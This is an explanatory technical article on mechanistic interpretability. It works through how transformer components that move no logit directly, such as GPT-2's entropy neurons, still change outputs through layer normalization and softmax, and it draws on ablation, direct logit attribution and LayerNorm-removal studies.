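# When removing an apparently inert model component still changes behavior

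## What does it mean for a component to be inert, and what counts as removing it?

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these predictions by the model's internal parts. Researchers in the field commonly judge how much a part matters in one of two ways. They can measure how much the part's own output raises or lowers the right answer's score, or they can remove the part, run the rest of the model again, and see how the score changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried both on every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact. The two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers, though one would expect them to agree at least roughly.

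In one form of the mismatch, an inert component, meaning one that raises or lowers no score, still changes the output when someone removes it. How surprising this is depends on what "inert" and "remove" mean, and researchers use both terms in several ways.

### Parts that write to a shared sum

Most of this work relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The final residual stream $r$ is therefore a sum, $r=\sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) counts as a component anything that adds its output to this sum: an attention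 layer, a single attention head, an MLP layer, one neuron inside it, or the embedding. "Writing" to the stream means adding a vector to it, and "reading" from it means multiplying it by a matrix.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ up to $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Leaving out a constant that rescales the dot products, its attention weights and output are

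$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)},\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j .$$

This is a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to one, and raising one token's score lowers the weight on all the others. Textbooks usually describe the outputs of a layer's heads as stacked together and then mixed by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be split into one block per head, with exactly the same result as if each head added its own vector, so we can speak of a single head's output.

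An MLP layer works on one position at a time. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the layer's output as $W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}x+\beta_{in})+\beta_{out}$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied entry by entry. Each of those entries is a neuron. A neuron with activation $n_i$ adds $n_i w_{out}^{(i)}$ to the layer's output, a vector that always lies along the same line and whose length depends on the input.

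Before each layer reads the stream, and once more before the model computes its scores, a normalization step rescales the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and Chinchilla uses RMSNorm. For a stream $x$ with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\mu)^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2}}\odot\gamma .$$

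Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the normalization scale, a single number computed from the whole stream, so every component that has written to the stream influences it.

After the final normalization, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. In GPT-2 small, it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. A softmax, $p_v=e^{\ell_v}/\sum_u e^{\ell_u}$, then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

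### Direct contribution, direct effect, total effect

The mean subtraction, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are all simple enough to fold into the unembedding. Call the folded matrix $W$ and the leftover constant $b$. What remains of the normalization is the division by the scale $s(r)$:

$$\ell(r)=\frac{W r}{s(r)}+b .$$

If one treats $s(r)$ as a fixed number, the logits are a sum over components. The direct contribution of a component with output $c$ is its term in that sum,

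$$\mathrm{DC}(c)=\frac{W c}{s(r)},$$

and direct logit attribution is the procedure that computes it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) is a recent example: it fixes the scale at the value it had in the forward pass, so that the contributions add up to approximately the correct token's logit.

Taking $c$ out of the stream changes the scale as well. The direct effect allows for this. It subtracts $c$ just before the final normalization and divides by the new scale:

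$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\ell(r)-\ell(r-c)=\frac{Wr}{s(r)}-\frac{W(r-c)}{s(r-c)} .$$

The total effect also lets every later layer react. In the notation of causal inference, $\mathrm{do}(C=\tilde c)$ means running the model on the same input $x$ while forcing component $C$ to output $\tilde c$, and recomputing everything after it:

$$\mathrm{TE}(c\to\tilde c)=\ell(x)-\ell(x\mid \mathrm{do}(C=\tilde c)) .$$

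All three are positive when the component was raising the logit. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Only the final normalization follows a neuron in the last MLP layer, so replacing the neuron with zero gives a total effect equal to its direct effect. For earlier components, the two effects can differ by any amount.

The first two measures, direct contribution and direct effect, also differ substantially. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the direct contribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the direct effect's size (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as the formulas require. *Causal Localization of Evidence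 Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by projecting their outputs onto the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors, but does not assume that these scores add up to the effect of an intervention, because the final normalization and the later layers can be nonlinear.

Researchers use "direct effect" for different quantities. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda hold the scale at its original value, so their "direct effect" is the direct contribution defined above. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, use both "direct effect" and "direct contribution" for that quantity. Stolfo and colleagues study last-layer neurons and measure the change in the model's loss after setting a neuron to its average. They call this change the "direct effect" when they freeze the LayerNorm denominator and the "total effect" when they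 let it move. Their "total effect" is close to what Baroni and colleagues mean by a direct effect.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use a technique called path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output from a different prompt, freezes all the other attention heads at their original outputs, and recomputes the MLPs and layer norms. They therefore count an influence that passes through a later MLP as direct, while everyone else in this list counts it as indirect.

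### The indirect object task

Much of the later evidence comes from a task that Wang and colleagues also introduced, indirect object identification (IOI). The model gets an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the correct continuation is "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong.

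The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which match repeated patterns, help detect the duplicate. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, where they use that signal to alter the queries of the three name mover heads so that those heads attend less to John. The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers do the reverse and make the correct name less likely. Eight backup name movers contribute little to the copying until someone knocks out the name movers, and then take it over.

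### Five senses of "inert"

A claim that a component does nothing can mean any of the following. The conditions refer to the position where the model makes its prediction.

| Sense | Condition | What direct logit attribution shows |
|---|---|---|
| It writes zero | $c=0$ | Zero for every token |
| It writes where the unembedding does not read | $c\neq 0$ but $Wc\approx 0$ | Near zero for every token |
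| It adds the same amount to every logit | all entries of $Wc$ about equal | Not zero for a single token; zero for a logit difference |
| It has no effect when removed alone | total effect near zero | Any value, including a large one |
| It writes only what later components read | no direct contribution, but later outputs depend on it | Near zero for every token |

A direct logit attribution of zero shows only that a component adds nothing directly to the logits. Its output $c$ may be zero, it may be nonzero but ignored by the unembedding, or later layers may use it. To distinguish these cases, one has to measure the length of $c$ and then examine what the later layers do without it.

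A neuron whose activation is zero on some prompt adds nothing there, so setting it to zero changes nothing. But replacing the activation with its average over many prompts may well add a nonzero value, which can change the output. The effect of removing even this neuron can therefore depend on the baseline, the value that replaces the removed output.

A component could also write a long vector that the unembedding almost entirely discards. This is less obvious, because the unembedding maps a small space into a much larger one and doesn't have to discard anything. Stolfo and colleagues measured the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix, which show how strongly it amplifies each of 768 independent directions. The values drop close to zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. A few last-layer units, known as entropy neurons,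 write almost exclusively into these directions.

Shifting all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the correct token's logit. The usual remedy is centring. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average row from the unembedding matrix has the same effect, and a component that used to shift every logit equally then writes in a direction that nothing reads. Centring over a smaller set is riskier. Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and subtracted the average over only the four answer letters. They note that this hides any component that raises the logits of all four letters together, even though such a component makes the model answer with a letter in the first place.

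Whether removing a component alone has an effect depends on the rest of the model as well as on the component. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, although these are the heads that write the answer. They illustrate how this can happen with a simple model in which two identical circuits run side by side and the output needs only one, so removing either changes nothing. Some of the backup heads' response to ablation could in principle be a side effect of the changed normalization scale. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small by replaying the ablated runs with every LayerNorm denominator frozen. The known backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so most of it has another source.

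The choice of metric can also hide a component's effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that when a model is near its performance ceiling, removing a component can lower the model's confidence without changing the token it predicts, so accuracy stays the same.

Components that affect the prediction only through later components are the most ordinary of the five. A duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit writes at the second "John", several tokens before the prediction. Its direct contribution to the answer is exactly zero because, as McGrath and colleagues observe, only a component at the predicting position has a path to the logits that avoids attention heads. A component at the final token can also act mostly through later ones. Lieberum and colleagues found a head in layer 24 of Chinchilla that writes there and has a large total effect, nearly all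 of it indirect. It brings information about the right answer's text to that position, and later heads use it to pick the matching letter.

### What people do when they "remove" a component

The most common way to remove a component is to overwrite its output during a forward pass and let everything after it run as usual, which is what "ablation" normally means. If the replacement value comes from another prompt, the operation is a form of activation patching. People also run activation patching in the opposite direction, restoring one component's output from the uncorrupted prompt in a run on a corrupted one, but this can miss many of the components that matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the heads of GPT-2 small one by one on the IOI task. At most one of the three name movers stood out, whether they scored by probability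 or by logit difference.

Overwriting also has to happen in the right place. A head's result is a separate slice of numbers only until the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. Zeroing the same-numbered channels after that matrix, an easy mistake to make in code, does not remove the head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared this procedure with zeroing the head's slice before the matrix. Across heads, the effects of the two procedures were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

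Masking an attention key acts inside the head. It sets one token's attention score to minus infinity, so that token's weight becomes zero and the remaining weights grow until they again sum to one. Zeroing the token's value vector also stops the head from using the token, but it removes only the term $A_{ij}v_j$ and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the two methods give different outputs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the misleading name "head ablation" for a related intervention that gives every visible token the same attention weight. The head still writes an average of the value vectors and loses only its ability to weight some tokens more than others.

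An experimenter can also cut a single route from a component $A$ and leave the rest of its influence in place. The input to any later component $B$, before normalization, is a sum that includes $A$'s output, so Lieberum and colleagues subtract that output from $B$'s input and add the output $A$ has on another prompt. Every other component that reads $A$'s output still gets the original. Measuring the direct effect means cutting only the route to the final normalization. Path patching extends this to chosen sets of routes.

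Deleting weights is more permanent than overwriting a component's output, but the immediate effect is similar. Setting a head's block of the output matrix to zero is equivalent to overwriting the head's output with zeros at every position on every prompt. Overwriting can also be limited to particular positions. Wang and colleagues knock out a head at one token position and leave it working at the others, which no edit to the head's weights can do.

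Retraining a model without a part differs from ablating the part, because the remaining weights adjust. Baroni and colleagues did this with LayerNorm, which is not a component in the sense used so far, since it adds nothing to the stream. They replaced its scale with a fixed number. Doing so in all layers at once broke the model beyond repair. Doing it one LayerNorm at a time, with fine-tuning in between, gave a GPT-2 small with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, against 3.01 for a copy that kept its LayerNorms and had the same number of fine-tuning steps. But the 300 steps of training updated all the weights, so this compares two different models, whereas an ablation compares one model with and without a part.

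## How can a component that moves no logit act through layer normalization?

The final normalization divides the residual stream at each position by a single number that depends on every component writing there. A component can therefore change the logits of all tokens even if its own output adds nothing to them.

Suppose a component writes $c$ and the unembedding ignores it, so that $Wc=0$. Let $u$ be the sum of everything else in the stream. With the component, the logits are

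$$\ell(u+c)=\frac{Wu+Wc}{s(u+c)}+b=\frac{Wu}{s(u+c)}+b ,$$

and without it they are $Wu/s(u)+b$. The numerator is the same in both cases. If we leave the constant $b$ aside for a moment, the gap between any two tokens $A$ and $B$ obeys

$$(\ell_A-\ell_B)_{\text{with}}=\frac{s(u)}{s(u+c)}\,(\ell_A-\ell_B)_{\text{without}} .$$

Nothing in the factor depends on $A$ or $B$, so the component multiplies every logit difference in the vocabulary by the same number. For RMSNorm, where the scale is proportional to the length of the vector,

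$$\frac{s(u+c)^2}{s(u)^2}=1+\frac{|c|^2+2\,u\cdot c}{|u|^2}.$$

If $c$ is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, the middle term $u\cdot c$ is zero and the scale can only grow, so every gap shrinks. If $c$ instead partly cancels what other components have written in the same ignored directions, $u\cdot c$ is negative, so the scale can fall and the gaps can widen. LayerNorm works the same way once each vector's mean is subtracted.

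### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a stream has two entries and passes through an RMSNorm without learned weights. The rest of the model writes $(3,0)$ and the component writes $(0,4)$. Token $A$'s logit is the first coordinate after normalization, and token $B$'s is minus that coordinate. Neither logit includes the second normalized coordinate, so the component's direct contribution to both is exactly zero.

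With the component, the stream is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Its scale is $5/\sqrt2\approx3.54$, and the first coordinate becomes $3/3.54\approx0.85$. Without the component, the scale is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$, and the first coordinate becomes 1.41.

| | With the component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Normalization scale | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| Logit gap between A and B | 1.70 | 2.83 |
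| Probability of A | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Loss if A is the right answer | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Loss if B is the right answer | 1.87 | 2.89 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. Removing the component raises the probability of $A$, which lowers the loss if $A$ is correct and raises it by much more if $B$ is correct. In general, slightly sharpening the probabilities lowers the loss when the correct token's logit is above the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities, and raises it otherwise.

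Someone who removed the component but kept the old scale of 3.54 would see no change, because the first coordinate would still be 3. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so it misses the effect.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the tokens in the same order. Accuracy therefore doesn't change, and neither does text generated by always taking the most likely token, but sampled text does. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how sure a model is when it answers from retrieved documents, likens the effect to raising the softmax temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the example, the component raises the temperature from 1 to 5/3.

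The constant $b$ includes the contribution of LayerNorm's learned bias $\beta$, which passes through the unembedding without being divided by the scale. If $b$ is higher for one token and the rest of the stream contributes more to another, a change of scale can reverse their order. The order is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if $b$ is equal for every token, as it is in models that have no such bias.

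### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real models behave much like the component in the example. Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons in GPT-2 that had unusually large output weights but hardly interacted with the unembedding, and speculated that they added a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) independently found the same neurons. They showed that forcing up these neurons' activations changed the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary) more than doing the same to other neurons, and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues later traced this effect to the final LayerNorm.

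They searched the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its output weights and every token's unembedding vector, then took the variance of these values over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron changes all logits by about the same amount, which the softmax cancels. A few neurons had both a very low variance and a large weight norm. This is strange because the model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should have shrunk any weights that brought no benefit.

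A low variance could mean that a neuron pushes every token's logit equally or that it hardly pushes any of them. These neurons hardly pushed any, because they write into the dozen or so directions that the unembedding nearly discards. They match the example closely but not exactly, since those directions still have a very small effect on the logits.

To test whether the effect really runs through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues compared their two measurements of a neuron's effect, with the LayerNorm denominator free and with it frozen. Replacing a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar n_i$ turns the stream after the last layer into

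$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)} .$$

The ablation replaces the neuron's output with its average, which removes only the part that varies with the input. The measured effect is the mean absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. Much of the effect could have canceled out in a signed average, because rescaling the logits lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others.

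Fixing the scale made a large difference to the effect of six entropy neurons, reducing it for some to a small fraction of what it was with the scale free, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Across the whole layer, the neurons that wrote most heavily into the discarded directions also depended most on LayerNorm for their effect.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating them changed the entropy but seldom changed the top token. The layer normalization scale accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, may explain part of this variation. When two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower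 singular values in its unembedding, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. Lower values would give entropy neurons more room to write to the residual stream without moving the logits directly, but the comparison covered only the unembedding, not the neurons.

The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small seems to work as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average, the model did slightly better where it was already right and much worse where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model was about to wrongly follow "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron fired and reduced the loss from that error.

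The neuron is most active on repeated text. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 small predicts the second copy very confidently. Capping the neuron's activation during the second copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text with repeated phrases of six tokens. The neuron has almost no direct effect on the logits, but its activation appears to depend on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the main induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the sequence, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4.

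Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence in a different way. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Because they change the logits directly, direct logit attribution can detect them.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

Later work has found neurons that meet similar criteria in more recent models, but they are less cleanly inert. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) selected last-layer neurons from GPT-2, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that had a low variance over the vocabulary and a large share of their weights in the discarded directions. They did not require a large weight norm, and in Llama-3-8B the selected neurons had smaller norms than the others. A short vector has little effect on the length of the stream, so it is less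 plausible that these neurons act through rescaling in that model.

Their prompts contradict what the model learned in training. One reads "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which the model can continue with "Italy" from the context, "France" from training, or something else. They set the selected neurons to their average activations and counted how often the model switched between these three kinds of answer. In Phi-1.5, ablating twelve neurons switched 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither source to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of twelve neurons. Only 0.4% of the answers that had come from training switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. The overall switching rate was in the top 1% of random sets for Phi-1.5, and about as extreme for Llama-3-8B and GPT-2. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B and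 Pythia-1.4B, where the rate was at roughly the 91st and 92nd percentiles.

These switches are few, but a pure rescaling should produce almost none, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the most likely token, and changing the temperature does not change which token that is. Llama-3-8B has neither a normalization bias nor an unembedding bias, so the constant $b$ cannot explain its switches either. The selected neurons must have changed some logits relative to others through the small part of their output that the unembedding maps to logits. "Moves no logit" is therefore an approximation for such neurons, and it can fail when two answers are nearly tied.

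*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It selects the ten neurons with the lowest variance over the vocabulary from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms. The base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, and the shared ones had very similar weight statistics, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference. If the evidence comes only from weights, I would make a weaker claim, because two models with identical output weights can still differ in how strongly the neurons fire, and the normalization scale depends on that firing. *INTRYGUE* raises a separate doubt about the link from induction heads to entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues showed this link for exact repetition and short repeated phrases, which leaves open whether it holds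 when a model has to weigh a retrieved document against its own knowledge.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If these neurons act through the normalization scale, they should stop having an effect in a model whose scale is fixed. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made such a model by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on 500 million tokens, and its loss stayed within about 0.05 of the original's. Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL model.

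Baroni and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm's scale with a constant, its average value at the moment of removal. They started with the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs, then removed those that feed the queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and lastly the final LayerNorm. During training, an extra penalty discouraged the scale from varying between positions. The controls kept their LayerNorms and followed the same learning-rate schedule without the penalty. The losses were measured on text from the Pile, a large public corpus, after filtering out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

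| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm are 0.03 to 0.10 worse than the originals, but some of that gap comes from the fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Large, almost all of it does. The fine-tuned control, which keeps LayerNorm, is 0.073 worse than the original, and removing LayerNorm adds only 0.009. In the small model, most of the gap comes from removing LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap.

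The filtered results omit one severe failure. On unfiltered text, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median was close to the original's. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused this. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss at some tokens ran into the millions. A working final LayerNorm prevents losses this large because it gives the vector a fixed length before applying the learned weights, which limits the size of the logits. Using a constant scale instead removes that limit.

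Baroni and colleagues then studied the entropy neurons, which they also call confidence neurons. The same three neurons stood out in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. In all three models, they had large weights and wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding discards. Replacing their activations with averages changed the loss noticeably in the original, less in the control, and not at all without LayerNorm. Ablating all three together in the original lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed.

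The algebra above implies that a write with $Wc=0$ loses its effect once the scale is constant. The experiment shows that these neurons come close enough to that condition that no measurable effect remains. It also shows that fine-tuning alone weakens them, for reasons that are not settled. Baroni and colleagues noticed that the set of discarded directions was slightly smaller in the fine-tuned models, which may be part of the reason.

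The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) The evidence is mixed on whether the disabled neurons explain all of this. Ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small brought its entropy down to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, the control had a lower entropy (2.358) than the model without LayerNorm (2.381). Ablating XL's top three entropy neurons together also shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The mechanism allows for this, because a write can shrink the scale as well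 as enlarge it, but nobody has shown that this is what happens in XL.

### What improves for attribution, and what does not

The gap between a component's direct contribution and its direct effect, which disappears without LayerNorm, comes entirely from the change of scale. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DC}(c)=W(u)\left(\frac{1}{s(u+c)}-\frac{1}{s(u)}\right).$$

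The component's own output appears only in the scale. The change in scale multiplies $Wu$, the contribution of the rest of the stream. If the rest of the stream gives a token a logit of 15 and removing a head lowers the scale by 1%, the change in scale alone moves the logit by about 0.15, which may well be more than the head contributes directly.

This helps to explain why direct logit attribution had an average error of 49% in GPT-2 small. The error fell to 0% when LayerNorm was removed. Fine-tuning does not account for that fall, because the error was 58% (confidence interval 39% to 75%) in the fine-tuned control, which kept LayerNorm.

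Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve as well. This method estimates the effect of activation patching from gradients, so that one doesn't have to run the model again for every component:

$$f(a_{\text{clean}})-f(a_{\text{corrupt}})\approx\nabla f(a_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

Here $a$ is the activation to be patched, and $f$ is the output measure, such as a logit difference, in the run on the corrupted prompt. LayerNorm seemed a likely source of the method's errors. Lengthening the stream without changing its direction leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient is zero in that direction. A large patch can also move the stream so far that the gradient no longer predicts the patch's effect well.

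They compared the two methods on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, patching the whole residual stream before each layer. Removing LayerNorm made no real difference, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining errors probably come from the attention softmax and the MLPs, which are also nonlinear and still couple the model's components after LayerNorm is removed.

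The model without LayerNorm also differs from the original in other ways, which matters if it is used as a stand-in. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Yet 45% of heads still give that token at least 30% of their attention, down from 55%, so its unusual length can't be the only reason they attend to it.

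The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This is too strong, because the experiment shows only that GPT-2 can learn to do nearly as well without it. The 2026 conference version has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and says that LayerNorm is "not essential" for comparable performance in these models. Baroni, Khara and colleagues list two open questions in their conference slides: whether the removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and why the resulting models are overconfident.

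A different method for removing normalization suggests that the final normalization is the hardest to remove. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) fades out the normalization layers together during training. By default it keeps the final one to anchor the scale, but it can also remove this one if an added loss term holds the scale near a target. The default therefore keeps the only normalization that last-layer entropy neurons need.

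### Couplings before the last layer

A neuron in the last layer can only rescale the final logits, but an earlier component also changes the scale for later layers. Each layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so a component can affect almost every later one, even those whose weights don't read anything it writes, as Baroni and colleagues point out. The resulting changes to the logits need not be a uniform rescaling.

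LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a separate scale at each position, so the score that an attention head gives to another token depends on the scale at the current position, through the query, and the scale at that token, through the key. If a component enlarges the scale at the current position, all of the head's scores shrink together and its attention becomes more even. Enlarging the scale at one of the other tokens shrinks only that token's score.

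Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 9, which the softmax turns into 73% and 27% of the attention. A component then writes a vector at the first token that the head's matrices map to zero, but that raises the layer normalization scale there by 20%. The first score falls to 8.3 while the second stays at 9, so the first token now gets 34% of the attention and the second 66%. If the scores had been negative, the same change would have increased the first token's share. If the head copies whatever it attends to, this shift may change the model's top prediction. The same write just before the unembedding could not have changed it.

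MLPs can also turn a change of scale into more than a rescaling of their output. A neuron computes $\phi(w\cdot x/s+\beta)$, where the scale $s$ divides only the first term. If $w\cdot x/s$ is 1.5 and the bias $\beta$ is −1, the input to $\phi$ is 0.5. Doubling the scale makes it −0.25, which switches off a neuron that responds only to positive inputs. Other neurons in the layer, with different biases, may barely change. Each change is added to the residual stream and alters the next scale. Some of the self-repair that researchers see after an ablation also comes from changed scales.

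Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, generalize the point about attention. They start from the observation that a head often needs only one kind of information. To find the previous token, for instance, it needs each token's position and not the token's identity. If the model stores these in separate directions, the stream is a sum such as $x=x_{pos}+x_{type}+x_{prev}$, where the last term records the type of the preceding token. A matrix $P_{pos}$ can pick out the position exactly. But with normalization in front of the layer, the head gets

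$$P_{pos}\frac{x}{|x|}=\frac{x_{pos}}{|x_{pos}+x_{type}+x_{prev}|} .$$

The direction is right, but the length now depends on the token's identity and on its predecessor. No choice of weights in the head can undo this, because the division has already happened. The only escape is for the total length never to vary. Expanding the square,

$$|x|^2=|x_{pos}|^2+|x_{type}|^2+|x_{prev}|^2+2\,(\text{dot products between the parts}),$$

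one can see what that takes if the parts are to vary independently. Each part must have a constant length and all of them must be perpendicular to one another. Each kind of information then lives on the surface of a sphere, and the spheres are orthogonal. An entropy neuron breaks this rule, since the length of what it writes changes with the input. In the last layer the same interference that Menary and colleagues treat as a threat to attention serves to regulate confidence.

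They also work out how much interference a head can take. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is insensitive to small changes in the scores, because the winner still wins by a wide margin. Past a threshold it jumps to a different token, which they call circuit collapse. If the winning token has score $w_*$ and a rival has score $w_t$, both positive, and interference stretches their keys by small fractions $\kappa_*$ and $\kappa_t$, the rival takes over when

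$$\frac{w_*}{w_t}<\frac{1+\kappa_t}{1+\kappa_*} .$$

Stretching the query alone cannot cause a collapse, for the reason given above: it changes all the scores by the same factor.

To see how sensitive a trained model might be, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers. Of the vectors that the heads attended to, 90% had lengths within 20% of the median, which is close to the constant length that the theory requires. They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values. Noise of 1% in every layer cut accuracy by at least 10%, mainly by disrupting heads that spread their attention widely. Heads that focused on one token were stable at that level, and 1% of their attention patterns collapsed when the noise reached 11%. Two variants of the model reached the same rate of collapse at 7.5% and 5.5% noise.

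They also tried normalizing the queries, keys and values after the head's matrices have extracted the relevant information, so that information in other directions cannot interfere. The altered model did about as well as the original on familiar sums (91.0% of tokens correct, against 91.4%) but generalized worse to harder ones, with 46.8% against 66.7% on the most complex set.

All of this noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues did not observe one subspace interfering with another in a trained model. They expect training to limit this interference on familiar inputs, but see a greater risk with combinations that are new to the model, which an ablation can easily create. Their noise was also independent for each head, whereas removing a real component changes the scale at a position for every head in the next layer that reads that position.

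## How can a token or component with nothing to contribute act through softmax?

Attention weights and output probabilities both come from a softmax, which divides a fixed total, so an item can matter just by taking a share. Similarly, a component can act through the normalization scale without directly changing any logit.

### Zeroing a value and masking a key

For one attention head at one position, let $a_k$ be the score for token $k$, $s_k$ its softmax weight, and $v_k$ its value vector. The head's output before the output matrix is $o=\sum_k s_k v_k$.

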